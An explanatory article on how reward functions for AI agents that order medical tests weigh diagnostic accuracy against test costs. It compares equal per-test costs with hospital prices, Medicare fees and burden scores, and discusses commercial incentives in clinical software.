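# Reward Design for AI Agents That Order Medical Tests: Test Costs, Diagnostic Accuracy and Patient Benefit

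## What a diagnosis agent does and what its reward function controls

A diagnosis agent is an AI system that repeatedly chooses between asking for more information about a patient and committing to a diagnosis. It starts with little information, such as the patient's age, sex and complaint. It can then question the patient and order blood tests or scans, using each result to decide what to do next, until it names a disease. Much medical AI has the easier task of returning an answer from a finished record, which contains the results of every test that a doctor thought worth ordering. A diagnosis agent also has to choose the tests, which cost money, take time and sometimes hurt. But a patient who gets too few tests may go home with the wrong diagnosis.

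Designers seldom tell a diagnosis agent which tests to order and when, because nobody knows the best sequence for most patients. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) rules out teaching the agent to choose tests from examples of correct choices for this reason. Designers instead write a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a numerical score for its actions and its final diagnosis, and use reinforcement learning to find the behaviour that scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) describes reinforcement learning as trial and error, in which an agent acts, receives feedback, and adjusts its later actions to collect the most reward in the long run.

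The state is the situation in which the agent must act, which in diagnosis is everything the agent has found out about the patient so far. An action is one move, such as ordering a test. An episode runs from the first complaint to the final diagnosis. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action based on the state, and training improves this rule. Liu and colleagues compare a policy to a clinical protocol, but one that can take in far more detail about the individual patient. In the intensive-care work they review, an action is usually a drug dose, which changes the patient's condition, whereas a diagnostic test normally changes only what the agent knows.

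### One patient, from complaint to score

Suppose a patient has symptoms that weakly suggest a disease. Among people of the same age with the same symptoms, one in five has the disease, so the pretest probability (the chance of disease before the test result is known) is 20%. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) and *EvoClinician* (2026), the agent can then ask a question, order a test or submit a diagnosis. Submitting a diagnosis ends the episode.

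Suppose the agent orders a hypothetical test with a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of sick patients, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it clears 90% of healthy patients. The results for 1,000 patients like this one would be as follows.

| | Has the disease | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Negative result | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

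Of the 260 patients with a positive result, 180 have the disease, or 69%. Of the 740 with a negative result, 20 have it, or 2.7%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same figures without the head count:

P(disease, given a positive result) = (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

P(disease, given a negative result) = (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 2.7%

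For a given test, the rarer the disease, the less likely it is that a patient who tests positive has it. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* gives the example of a mammogram with 90% sensitivity and a 9% false-positive rate, used in a population where 1% of women have breast cancer. A woman who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having cancer, not 90%. According to the studies the paper cites, most physicians do not know how to calculate this chance. Counting people, as in the table, makes the calculation easier.

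An agent may not do this Bayesian arithmetic. Bani-Harouni and colleagues built an agent with two parts. The first outputs the most likely disease and a confidence score from 0 to 10, and the second then picks an action. Other agents have no separate step for estimating the disease, and a network maps the known facts directly to the next action. The Bayesian figures are the probabilities a perfectly informed agent would assign, so other agents can be judged against them.

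Suppose the reward function gives +1 for a right diagnosis and −1 for a wrong one, and subtracts 0.05 for each test. When the patient's result is positive and the agent diagnoses the disease, the episode scores 0.95 if the patient has it and −1.05 if not. The agent has a 69% chance of being right, so the expected score is about 0.33. After a negative result, a diagnosis of "healthy" has an expected score of about 0.90. Over all 1,000 patients, an agent that tests each patient once and follows the result is right 900 times and averages 0.75. An agent that skips the test and calls everyone healthy is right 800 times and averages 0.60, so training on this reward function will favour testing.

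Raising the test cost from 0.05 to 0.25 reverses which policy earns more reward, even though the test's accuracy and the patients' health are unchanged. Testing now averages 0.55 and guessing still averages 0.60, so the better policy under this reward function is to tell all 200 sick patients that they are healthy.

### The general objective

Written out in general, the agent's task is to find the policy that maximises

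E[ U(d, y) − Σ c(a) ]

Here y is the patient's actual disease, d is the agent's diagnosis, and U(d, y) is the value the designer assigns to that diagnosis for that patient. The sum is over the tests ordered in the episode, and c(a) is the cost of test a. E is the expected value, the average over the patients the agent might see and the test results that might come back.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) uses almost exactly this form in its simulated clinics, where an agent loses 0.03 for each question. If it asks three questions and then takes an action worth 0.90, it scores 0.90 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.81. U is a table with a value for each pair of true condition and final action, so the same action can score well for a mild case and badly for a severe one. The +1 and −1 in the fictitious example are a very crude version of this table because they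 treat all errors alike.

Other designs penalize testing differently. *Effective Medical Test Suggestions Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2019) subtracts the same amount from the reward for every test. Bani-Harouni and colleagues penalize a CT scan more than a simple blood test. *CDPR* (Peng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) penalizes both the number of tests and their total price, with a separate weight for each, and adds a penalty for requesting an unavailable examination.

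Murphy and Saenz train their model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method now common for language models. The model attempts the same case eight times, the reward function scores each attempt, and the update makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Suppose two attempts at the fictitious case both reach the right diagnosis, one after a single test and the other after four. They score 0.95 and 0.80, so the update favours the shorter workup. Peng and colleagues point out that a reward for correctness alone would give the wasteful attempt and the efficient one the same score. Even with a penalty for tests, a single score at the end does not show which of the four tests was worth ordering, so some designers add intermediate rewards for steps along the way.

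The attempts also need a source of test results, and the set-ups use very different ones. Murphy and Saenz draw each patient's findings from a simulator whose probabilities they know exactly, so they can compute the best possible policy and compare the trained one with it. Bani-Harouni and colleagues use the hospital records of 2,400 patients with one of four abdominal diseases. When the agent requests a test that the patient never had, the program returns a message that the test is unavailable and prompts the agent to choose another. Nori and colleagues first tried the same kind of message but found that it revealed which requests were not leading toward the diagnosis. They now have a language model invent a result consistent with the rest of the case.

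Fixed limits can restrict testing alongside the reward function. Murphy and Saenz cap an episode at 10 or 12 turns, depending on the task, and *EvoClinician* also sets a maximum. Within such limits, the balance between U and c determines how many tests the agent orders, which ones, and when it stops.

### Networks, language models and prompts

Agents built in very different ways can pursue this objective. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Effective Medical Diagnosis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks on tables of laboratory values. The state is a row of numbers with a marker for each missing value. One task is to detect abnormal levels of ferritin, a protein that stores iron, using a table that covers 39 tests in 43,472 patients. The laboratory runs these tests in six panels, so the agent has eight possible actions. It can order one of the six panels, each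 with its own cost, or declare the patient positive or negative. One part of the system estimates the missing values, another estimates the probability of each diagnosis, and a third picks the next action.

Such a network cannot use a radiologist's report, because the report is text. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues tried Yu's method on their abdominal patients, it identified no cases of cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder for which ultrasound is the standard test. Their own agent is a language model, as are most of those that appeared in 2025 and 2026. Its state is a running text that contains the patient's history, followed by each test requested and its result. Its action is also text, which a program reads and carries out. Peng and colleagues' agent can request any examination it can name, rather than choosing from a fixed list.

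Some language-model agents learn from a reward function as just described. *MedAction* (2026), for instance, trains a model of 27 billion parameters with one reward for the diagnosis and another for the tests. Others have no reward function. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, for example, built MAI-DxO, in which a single off-the-shelf language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and one checks the panel's work for consistency. The fifth, "Dr. Stewardship", is instructed to argue for cheaper tests when they would be equally useful and to veto expensive ones that are unlikely to reveal much. An optional budget tracker estimates what the tests will cost and lets the panel cancel them. None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

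Prompted agents are a serious alternative to trained ones. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (October 2026) covered a study in *Science* in which a step-by-step tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. A hospital can also rewrite a prompted agent's instructions in an afternoon, without retraining. But an instruction to veto low-yield tests doesn't specify how low is too low, so the threshold depends on how the model interprets the wording. Nori and colleagues measure accuracy and dollars separately and don't state how much money a given gain in accuracy is worth. To train an agent, someone has to write that figure down, which lets others inspect it and object to it.

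### An older idea, and its condition

The objective is much older than these agents. Nori and colleagues trace sequential diagnosis by computer to Gorry and Barnett's 1968 work on kidney disease, and to later systems for pathology and trauma that combined Bayesian probability with decision theory. Some of these reached expert level, but the systems did not spread widely, largely because experts had to supply the probabilities linking each finding to each disease.

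Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich (2005), in *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies*, instead learn the probabilities from patient records and aim to minimise the combined cost of tests and misdiagnosis. In their example, a doctor asks a patient's age, which costs $0.50, measures the body mass index for $1, and diagnoses the patient as healthy. The patient has diabetes, and the misdiagnosis adds $100, an illustrative figure that they say would probably be much higher in reality. The total cost is $101.50. Some earlier researchers had biased their programs towards cheap tests but counted errors separately. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich call that problem ill-defined because it doesn't specify how many errors a saving is worth.

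The second example shows what the objective adds to a plain count of errors. A policy for diabetes measures body mass index first, at a cost of 1, and orders an insulin test, at 22.78, only for the half of patients whose index is large. Its expected total cost is 28.99. If the order is reversed, so that every patient has the insulin test, the expected total cost rises to 40.14. The two policies agree on every patient's diagnosis, and each is wrong 19% of the time.

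Minimising cost is equivalent to maximising reward with the sign changed. In the fictitious example, subtracting 1 from every score changes no ranking. Expressed as costs, a correct diagnosis is then 0, a wrong one is 2 and each test is 0.05. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich observe that choosing a policy is hardest when the costs of testing and misdiagnosis are similar. If tests are almost free, the best policy is to run all of them, and if errors carry almost no penalty, the best policy is to run none. They also list their model's simplifications: tests neither harm nor help the patient, results arrive before the next decision, repeating a test gives the same answer, and ordering several blood tests together earns no discount.

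The objective also rests on a more basic assumption, that a needle, a bill, a week of waiting and a missed disease can all be measured on a single numerical scale. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich state this explicitly. They write that the scale need not be money, but it must make sense to choose actions by their expected total on it, and they point to research on deriving such values from patients' own preferences. *EvoClinician* reports its costs in normalised units because billing varies between countries, and it lets users substitute their own cost table. The 0.05 in the fictitious example has no unit, but whoever chose it decided that a test is one-fortieth as bad as a wrong diagnosis.

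## Why some designers give every test the same cost

A designer who puts tests and errors on one scale still has to set c(a), the cost of each test. The simplest way is to use the same number for every test. Chen and colleagues, from the electronics company HTC and Stanford University, did this in 2019. They said they set equal costs "to optimize patient benefits, not hospital profit".

### The 2019 study

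The researchers wanted to save patients' time. A patient waits to see a doctor, leaves to have tests, and returns another day for the results. If software suggested the tests beforehand, the patient could bring the results to the first appointment. Suggesting tests one at a time would create more trips, so the agent orders a whole set at once.

The agent begins each episode with the patient's demographic details and one symptom, then asks about other symptoms one by one. After that, it either names a disease immediately or first orders any set of tests from a list of 36 and receives all the results together. If it asks more than nine questions, it receives the same penalty as for a wrong diagnosis.

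A list of 36 tests allows 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, sets, far too many for a network to score separately. Chen and colleagues therefore have the network output 36 probabilities, one for each test. During training, the program uses each test's probability to decide at random whether to include it. The most likely set consists of every test whose probability is at least one half, so finding it takes only 36 comparisons.

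The reward for the testing stage is

r = −c × |Λ|

where Λ is the chosen set and |Λ| is the number of tests in it. Five tests cost 5c, whichever five they are. The agent also gains a fixed amount for a right diagnosis, loses a fixed amount for a wrong one, and earns a bonus for each abnormality it finds.

The researchers generated artificial patients from a hospital's tables of how often each disease produces each symptom and test result, making every disease equally common. They trained the agent on a million of these patients and tested it on another 100,000. They compared it with REFUEL, an earlier program from the same group that asks about symptoms but orders no tests.

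| Possible diseases | First guess right, REFUEL | First guess right, with tests | Disease in top five, REFUEL | Disease in top five, with tests | Patients sent for tests | Tests per tested patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 54.69% | 64.74% | 80.88% | 89.75% | 47.59% | 4.77 |
| 300 | 48.28% | 56.18% | 74.04% | 84.87% | 43.40% | 4.31 |
| 400 | 42.82% | 49.83% | 65.60% | 79.73% | 35.60% | 6.03 |

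With 200 possible diseases, the agent's first guess was right about 10 percentage points more often than REFUEL's. It sent just under half the patients for tests and ordered an average of 4.77 for each, or about 2.3 per patient overall. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from other differences between the two programs. But the agent did learn to be selective. During training, the average number of tests fell, while the number of abnormal results it found rose sharply and then held steady.

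Chen and colleagues never trained a second agent with a separate cost for each test, so their experiments show that equal costs can produce a workable agent, but not whether patients fare better with equal costs than with separate ones. Separate costs were already a familiar alternative. *Cost-Sensitive Diagnosis and Learning Leveraging Public Health Data* (2019), for instance, describes a reward with a separate cost for each item of information.

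### The argument behind the sentence

The paper defends equal costs only in the quoted sentence, so the argument given here is a reconstruction. Equal costs keep the agent from preferring some tests to others for reasons unrelated to the patient's illness. If each test's cost came from a hospital's accounts, the agent would favour cheaper tests, and whoever kept the accounts could change which tests it ordered by changing the figures.

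A little algebra makes the point exact. Let V(k) be the highest expected score for the diagnosis that any set of k tests can achieve. Leaving aside the bonus for abnormal results, an agent with equal costs maximises

V(k) − ck

When every test has the same cost c, the deduction is the same for every set of k tests, so the best set of that size is the most informative one. The value of c affects how many tests the agent orders but not which tests it picks for a given k, whereas separate costs would affect both.

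Patients also have reason to want fewer tests, whatever the price, because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If a healthy person takes five independent tests, each with a specificity of 95%, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A cheap test can lead to worry and follow-up as easily as an expensive one, which is a fair argument for giving every test the same cost.

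Other designers use equal costs for more practical reasons. *AFABench* (2025) is a benchmark for active feature acquisition, which means choosing what information to obtain, at a cost, before making a prediction. The paper acknowledges that medical tests can cost money, take time and compromise privacy. It also notes that results were hard to compare because researchers had tested their methods on inconsistent datasets and costs. According to *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026), the benchmark's protocol gives every feature a cost of 1, so a budget of 10 covers ten features. Real costs are also often unavailable. Bernardino, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) tested their method on four datasets in *Sampling-guided exploration of active feature selection policies*, and only one came with real costs.

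Designers who follow these conventions are not claiming anything about whom the testing benefits. Chen and colleagues do make such a claim, which requires them to assume also that an agent that took account of money would favour whatever is profitable. Whether the agent would do so depends on which money the designer counts.

### Price, cost, payment and bill

A single test involves at least four amounts of money. The list price is the hospital's published standard charge. The cost of performing the test covers staff, equipment and supplies. The payment is what the hospital receives, usually from an insurer and the patient together, and the patient's bill is the patient's share of that payment. The hospital's margin is the payment minus the cost of performing the test.

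Medicare, the US public insurer for older Americans, does not pay one fixed amount for a test. GAO's *Medicare* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, explains that Medicare pays separately for performing a scan and for interpreting it. In 2010, performing a pelvic CT scan with dye accounted for 79% of the payment and interpreting it for 21%. Medicare also uses different payment systems for doctors' offices, outpatient departments and hospital wards.

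The price of the same test can depend on where it is done. *Higher Medicare Spending On Imaging And Lab Services* (2022) examined primary care doctors whose practices joined hospitals or health systems. More of their patients' tests then took place at hospital sites, and Medicare's average payment rose by $6.38 for an imaging test and $0.57 for a laboratory test. Over the study period, these increases added $40.2 million to Medicare's spending on imaging and $32.9 million to its spending on laboratory tests.

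In a hypothetical example, tests A and B each raise the chance of a correct diagnosis by 10 percentage points.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $90 | $1,200 |
| Cost of performing it | $10 | $150 |
| Payment received | $14 | $400 |
| Patient's bill (part of the payment) | $3 | $80 |
| Margin | $4 | $250 |

As before, a right diagnosis scores +1 and a wrong one −1, so raising accuracy by 10 percentage points is worth 0.20. Suppose each $100 spent on a test subtracts 0.05. Ordering each test then changes the expected score as follows.

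| What the reward function does | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 0.05 for any test | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Subtracts the list price | 0.155 | −0.400 |
| Subtracts the cost of performing the test | 0.195 | 0.125 |
| Subtracts the payment received | 0.193 | 0.000 |
| Subtracts the patient's bill | 0.199 | 0.160 |
| Adds the margin | 0.202 | 0.325 |

Every rule that subtracts money steers the agent towards test A, on which the hospital earns $4. Only the last rule steers it towards test B. Under that rule, test B would add 0.125 to the score even if it revealed nothing, so the agent would order it for every patient. Subtracting prices is therefore close to the opposite of maximising a hospital's profit, at least where the hospital earns a fee for each test.

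Scans of hospital inpatients are an exception, and they support the worry of Chen and colleagues more strongly than the table does. Medicare covers the cost of performing these scans through a facility payment. If a hospital receives one fixed sum for a patient's stay, an extra test brings in no revenue, and the hospital loses whatever the test costs to perform. A reward function that subtracts the cost of performing each test would then track the hospital's profit exactly, and the danger to the patient would be too little testing.

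Even when every test has the same cost and the reward function contains no dollar figures, whoever chooses the weights can also set them to increase profit. Suppose a third test raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by one percentage point, which adds 0.02 to the expected reward. The agent skips this test if the cost per test, c, is 0.05 but orders it if c is 0.01. If the test earns $20 in profit each time and the agent sees 100,000 such patients, lowering c from 0.05 to 0.01 brings in $2 million.

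### Doctors, hospitals and insurers with a stake in testing

Doctors who profit from scans order more of them. The 2012 report examined self-referral, in which doctors send patients to a facility in which they or their relatives have a financial interest, such as a scanner in their own office. In 2010, self-referring providers averaged 36.4 MRI referrals each, compared with 14.4 for other providers. Self-referring providers tended to have more patients, but they also made more referrals than providers with similar numbers of Medicare patients. Among providers with 50 or fewer Medicare patients, those who self-referred averaged 5.7 referrals and the others 3.2. Among those with more than 500, the averages were 71.1 and 29.7.

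GAO also followed providers who began to self-refer in 2009, for instance by buying a scanner or joining a practice that had one. Their average number of MRI referrals rose 67%, from 25.1 in 2008 to 42.0 in 2010. Over the same period, the averages fell slightly for providers who had self-referred all along and for those who never did. GAO estimated that self-referral led to 400,000 additional MRI and CT referrals in 2010, and that these cost Medicare about $109 million.

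The before-and-after comparison is good evidence, but a doctor who expects to order many scans has more reason to buy a scanner, so some of the rise might have happened anyway. Billing records also don't show which of the extra scans were unnecessary. Defenders of self-referral point to quicker diagnosis and the convenience of a scan in the doctor's own office. Figures GAO cites from Medicare's advisory commission weaken the convenience argument. Fewer than a quarter of MRI and CT scans took place on the same day as an office visit, and for brain MRI scans the figure was 8.4%.

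Young, Zepeda and colleagues (2021) used insurance claims from 2009 to 2016 to study whether MRI referrals for back, knee and shoulder pain were appropriate as doctors moved from independent practice to hospital employment. Doctors were more likely to order inappropriate scans once they worked for a hospital, according to Northeastern University's *Unnecessary MRI exams may be symptoms of a larger healthcare problem*. Canada shows a similar pattern. In Alberta, where doctors own many of the private imaging facilities, *Physician payment models and cardiac imaging in patients at low cardiovascular risk* found an association between how doctors are paid and how often low-risk patients get heart scans.

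Money is only one reason for overtesting. *Why clinicians overtest*, a review of the literature, found 21 articles that gave financial incentives or ownership of tests as a reason. But it also describes British general practitioners who turned down payments for monitoring patients with moderate kidney disease because they thought the monitoring was wrong. *Overuse of medical imaging and effects of payer-provider integration* notes that England's National Health Service and Finland's public hospitals also overuse imaging, and lists habit, gaps in knowledge, fear of lawsuits and patients' expectations among the causes. Leaving money out of a reward function does not address any of these causes.

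An insurer, by contrast, gains when patients have fewer tests, because it pays for them. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and the Capitol Forum examined EviCore, a company that decides on insurers' behalf whether to approve the scans and procedures that doctors request. EviCore's algorithm estimates each request's chance of approval. It automatically approves requests above a threshold and sends the rest to nurses and doctors, who may turn them down. Former employees said that when the company wanted more denials, it could turn what they called "the dial" and raise the threshold, for example from 75% to 95%.

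Some of EviCore's contracts reward it for spending less. If an insurer spends $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore takes over the payments, EviCore can keep whatever it saves or split the savings with the insurer. Cigna, which owns EviCore, said that EviCore follows current medical evidence and uses algorithms only to speed up approvals. It also said that the staff who develop the algorithm and negotiate contracts work separately from those who review requests.

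Such decisions can be hard to judge. In one of the cases, EviCore twice refused to approve a heart catheterisation, which typically costs about $3,500, for a 61-year-old welder with heart trouble. It later approved a stress test, which costs about $315. He died of cardiac arrest about 36 hours after the stress test. ProPublica consulted four cardiology experts. Three thought the catheterisation was appropriate, and the fourth would have chosen the stress test.

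The dial works much like c. It is a single number that applies to every request, and people with money at stake can still change it.

### Decision software that serves someone else

Char, Shah and Magnus (2018), in *Implementing Machine Learning in Health Care*, warned that companies could tune clinical software for profit. Without doctors knowing, the software might recommend drugs, tests or devices in which its designers or buyers hold a stake, or change where doctors refer their patients. Magnus told The Stanford Daily that such intentional bias worried him most. The paper's precedents, both from outside medicine, were Volkswagen's software for cheating on emissions tests and an Uber tool for avoiding law-enforcement officers.

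In January 2020, Practice Fusion, which sold software for patient records, agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid manufacturer. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The manufacturer's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it.

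The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had made thirteen other deals with drug companies. It said the companies helped choose the guidelines behind the alerts, set the criteria for when an alert would appear, and in some cases drafted its wording. Practice Fusion did not admit to these allegations.

Practice Fusion's alerts promoted drugs, but a later settlement concerned diagnostic tests. Modernizing Medicine, another seller of records software, agreed to pay $45 million. In *Modernizing Medicine Agrees to Pay $45 Million*, the Department of Justice alleges that the company took kickbacks from a pathology laboratory, Miraca, for steering its users there, and that the two companies gave doctors the software for free to increase Miraca's orders. No court has ruled on these allegations.

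Neither company used a reward function, so for diagnosis agents the cases show only that the motive and the opportunity exist. They also suggest that a sponsor could leave a competitor's test off the agent's list, or have the software send every sample to one laboratory. Giving every test the same cost would not prevent either. Commercial influence may also affect which problem a tool is designed to solve. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* argues that the spread of NarxCare, an algorithm used in opioid prescribing, fitted an industry account that blamed the opioid crisis on individuals' behaviour rather than on marketing.

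Baird, Kibbe and Lesandrini (2020), in *Stakeholder bias in best practice advisories*, propose a check that would catch more bias than equal test costs do. Designers would ask whether each major decision benefits patients at least as much as anyone else, write down whose interests the software serves, and have each party's influence examined by a different party. The paper includes algorithms among its sources of bias because an algorithm may optimise a "reward" such as a lower volume of care when it should be improving patients' health.

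Equal costs make such a check shorter, because an outsider has only one number to question. A schedule for 36 tests has 36 numbers, and a single self-serving entry could easily escape notice. The Practice Fusion settlement instead required an independent organisation, with no share in the proceeds, to approve any sponsored alert before the company could use it.

### What equal costs do to the choice of tests

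Bernardino and colleagues compared real test costs with equal ones, which the 2019 study did not do. They trained the same kind of agent twice on records of 531 heart patients, once with the real cost of each test in Canadian dollars and once with equal costs. The reward was accuracy minus a weight times the total cost. The agent favoured cheaper information when trained with real costs, but equal costs shifted it towards the expensive items, including a measurement that requires the patient to do an exercise test.

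This result follows from the algebra, since an agent that treats all tests as equally costly picks the most informative ones and ignores everything else about them. The comparison covers which tests the agents ordered but not what happened to the patients, so it doesn't show which agent was better for them. It does show that equal costs are not neutral, because they ignore that the exercise test in this comparison was both more expensive and harder on patients than the blood pressure reading.

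Equal costs can even raise a hospital's profit. In the invented example, suppose test B raises the chance of a right diagnosis by 11 percentage points instead of 10. Under equal costs, test B scores 0.17 and test A scores 0.15, so the agent orders test B every time. The hospital earns $250 per patient instead of $4, and one more patient in every hundred gets a right diagnosis. That may be worth paying for, but a reward function with equal costs can't weigh the extra diagnoses against the difference in price.

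The distortion was probably milder in the 2019 study, because Chen and colleagues left out imaging and used only tests with numerical results, such as blood and urine tests. Most of these place a similar burden on patients. An equal cost is much harder to defend for a longer list that includes both a blood count and a biopsy. Bernardino and colleagues name biopsy and nuclear imaging as tests that can be dangerous or uncomfortable. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* presents a case in between. For patients with glioma, a brain tumour, it uses expert-informed costs of 2 for pathology reports, 3 for mutation data and 4 for methylation data (a record of chemical marks on the DNA), a twofold range that equal costs would hide.

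Even for blood tests, the number of tests is an odd measure of the burden on a patient. One needle can fill the tubes for a dozen tests, so the second test adds far less burden than the first. The 2019 agent also orders all its tests at once, so a patient makes the same trip for one test as for six. The burden is closer to a fixed amount for having any tests, plus a little for each one. An agent trained with a penalty of that form would probably send fewer patients for tests and order more tests for those it did send.

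The count also depends on what the designer calls a test. Chen and colleagues give liver function testing as an example, but laboratories usually report it as a panel of several measurements. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) charges $0 to $15 for each panel, not for each value in it. Yu and colleagues' ferritin task has six panels and 39 tests. At 0.05 each, ordering everything costs 0.30 if the designer counts panels and 1.95 if the designer counts tests. The second figure is nearly as large as the difference in reward between a right diagnosis and a wrong one.

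Finally, giving every test the same cost c does not limit the value of c, which could be zero or prohibitively high. Chen and colleagues used an automated search called Hyperband to choose c, along with the rewards for right and wrong diagnoses. They explain in one sentence why the 36 costs should be the same, but they do not justify the value of c.

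## Prices, waiting time and patient burden as measures of test cost

A designer who does not assign every test the same cost has to decide how to measure cost. Some designers use prices, some use the minutes until a result arrives, and a few have tried to measure how unpleasant or risky a test is for the patient. These measures often rank tests differently, so two agents trained on the same patients may order different tests only because their designers measured cost differently.

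### A hospital's list prices

Bani-Harouni and colleagues set the cost of each test at its list price, using the standard charges that Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published for 2025 under US price-transparency rules. Their agent, LA-CDM, learns from the same hospital's records and can ask for a physical examination, four kinds of imaging and seven laboratory tests.

LA-CDM uses one language model, with 7 billion parameters, under two sets of instructions. One set makes it a "hypothesis agent" that names the most likely disease, and the other makes it a "decision agent" that picks the next action. Because the two agents share weights, training one also changes the other. Training rotates through three tasks, with 100 steps on each.

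In one task, the decision agent learns which action to take. It receives a fixed reward for a right diagnosis and a fixed penalty for a wrong one or for output in the wrong format, and it loses an amount proportional to the list price of each test. In another, the hypothesis agent learns to name the recorded disease from the incomplete records that come up along the way. The remaining task trains its confidence, using a reward that works like a bet. If the agent reports a confidence c, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, it receives log c when it is right and log(1 − c) when it is wrong. If its real chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

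p log c + (1 − p) log(1 − c)

The slope of this expression, p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), is zero when c = p, so the agent does best by reporting its real chance of being right. Training cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 6.9 to 3.7 percentage points. The decision agent needs a trustworthy confidence estimate because an overconfident hypothesis can end the workup too soon. Removing the hypothesis agent lowered mean accuracy from 82.3% to 78.5% but barely changed spending on tests.

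The hospital charges $50 for a urinalysis, $71 for a blood count, $1,288 for an ultrasound, $1,306 for a CT scan and $4,866 for an MRI. CT costs only about 1% more than ultrasound, although it uses ionising radiation, which can damage DNA, and ultrasound doesn't. The agent therefore chooses between them almost entirely by how much each is likely to reveal. MRI doesn't use ionising radiation either, but it costs nearly four times as much as CT, so the agent has a strong reason to avoid it even when a doctor might well prefer it, such as for a child or a pregnant woman.

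Blood test prices are just as poor a guide to what patients go through. A comprehensive metabolic panel, which checks the kidneys, the liver and the salts in the blood, costs $636. Two of these panels cost the agent about as much as a CT scan, though each needs only a small sample of blood.

To see what the price penalty does, Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained the agent without it.

| | Without the price penalty | With the price penalty |
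|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, appendicitis | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| Accuracy, cholecystitis | 81.4% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy, diverticulitis | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy, pancreatitis | 72.3% | 73.5% |
| Mean of the four | 82.3% | 81.3% |
| Spending per patient | $1,428 | $1,296 |

The penalty cut spending by $132 per patient, or 9%, and mean accuracy fell by one percentage point. The fall came from diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall, where accuracy dropped by seven points. This drop may be due to chance, because the test set has only about 240 patients, most of whom have other diseases, and accuracy on diverticulitis was 83.6% when the researchers retrained the agent with slightly different prices. Still, a designer who looked only at the mean would not notice that the savings might be making diagnosis less accurate for one group of patients.

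It is also hard to tell what the $132 saved per patient means for patients. The saving could come from ordering one fewer MRI for every 37 patients, which would spare a few people an hour in a scanner, or from ordering almost two fewer blood counts per patient, which would spare everyone a little blood.

### Medicare's fees and a language model's estimates

Peng and colleagues train on data from patients at the same Boston hospital but take their prices from Medicare's public fee schedules, which cover laboratory tests, doctors' services and outpatient procedures. The two sets of prices below are for tests that appear both on the hospital's list and in a sample case from Peng and colleagues' data.

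| Test | Hospital's list price | Price from fee schedules | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT (abdomen and pelvis in the sample case) | $1,306 | $29.73 | 44 |
| Comprehensive metabolic panel | $636 | $10.56 | 60 |
| Liver panel | $413 | $5.00 | 83 |
| Blood count | $71 | $6.47 | 11 |
| Urinalysis | $50 | $5.00 | 10 |

The ratio between the hospital's price and Medicare's varies widely from test to test, so switching lists changes which tests look expensive. A designer could make up the difference with a larger weight only if every price were lower by the same factor. A CT scan costs as much as 18 blood counts on the hospital's list and fewer than five on Medicare's, so an agent trained on the Medicare prices has less reason to try a blood count before ordering a scan. A liver panel costs nearly six times as much as a blood count on the hospital's list, but slightly less than a blood count on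 Medicare's.

Some of the Medicare-based figures look doubtful. The $29.73 price for a CT scan seems too low to cover both performing and interpreting the scan. Many items in the sample case cost exactly $5.00, including a tube of blood that the laboratory only kept in reserve, which suggests that $5.00 is a default price.

Peng and colleagues handle panels more sensibly than a plain price list would. They put sodium, potassium, creatinine and several other measurements in one billing group and charge the agent once for the group, however many of these tests it requests. The agent therefore does not pay six times for results that a laboratory produces and bills together.

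A designer without a price list can ask a language model to estimate the costs. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GraphDx*, have a model build a network that links diseases to symptoms and symptoms to the tests that could confirm them. The model also gives each test a cost level from 1 to 5 and an invasiveness multiplier of 1, 1.5 or 2. To suggest the next test, the program calculates

usefulness = value of what the test could confirm / (1 + cost level × invasiveness)

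GraphDx applies this formula directly, without training a policy on a reward function. The denominator ranges from 2 for a very cheap, harmless test to 11 for a very expensive, highly invasive one, a ratio of 5.5. On the Boston list, an MRI costs 97 times as much as a urinalysis. The coarse scale therefore penalizes expensive tests much less than prices would, so a test's invasiveness can affect the choice more.

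In one of the GraphDx cases, a premature baby had pauses in breathing during sleep and looked pale. A language model working without the network ordered a $2,500 sleep study and missed the underlying cause. GraphDx ordered a $50 blood count, which revealed anaemia.

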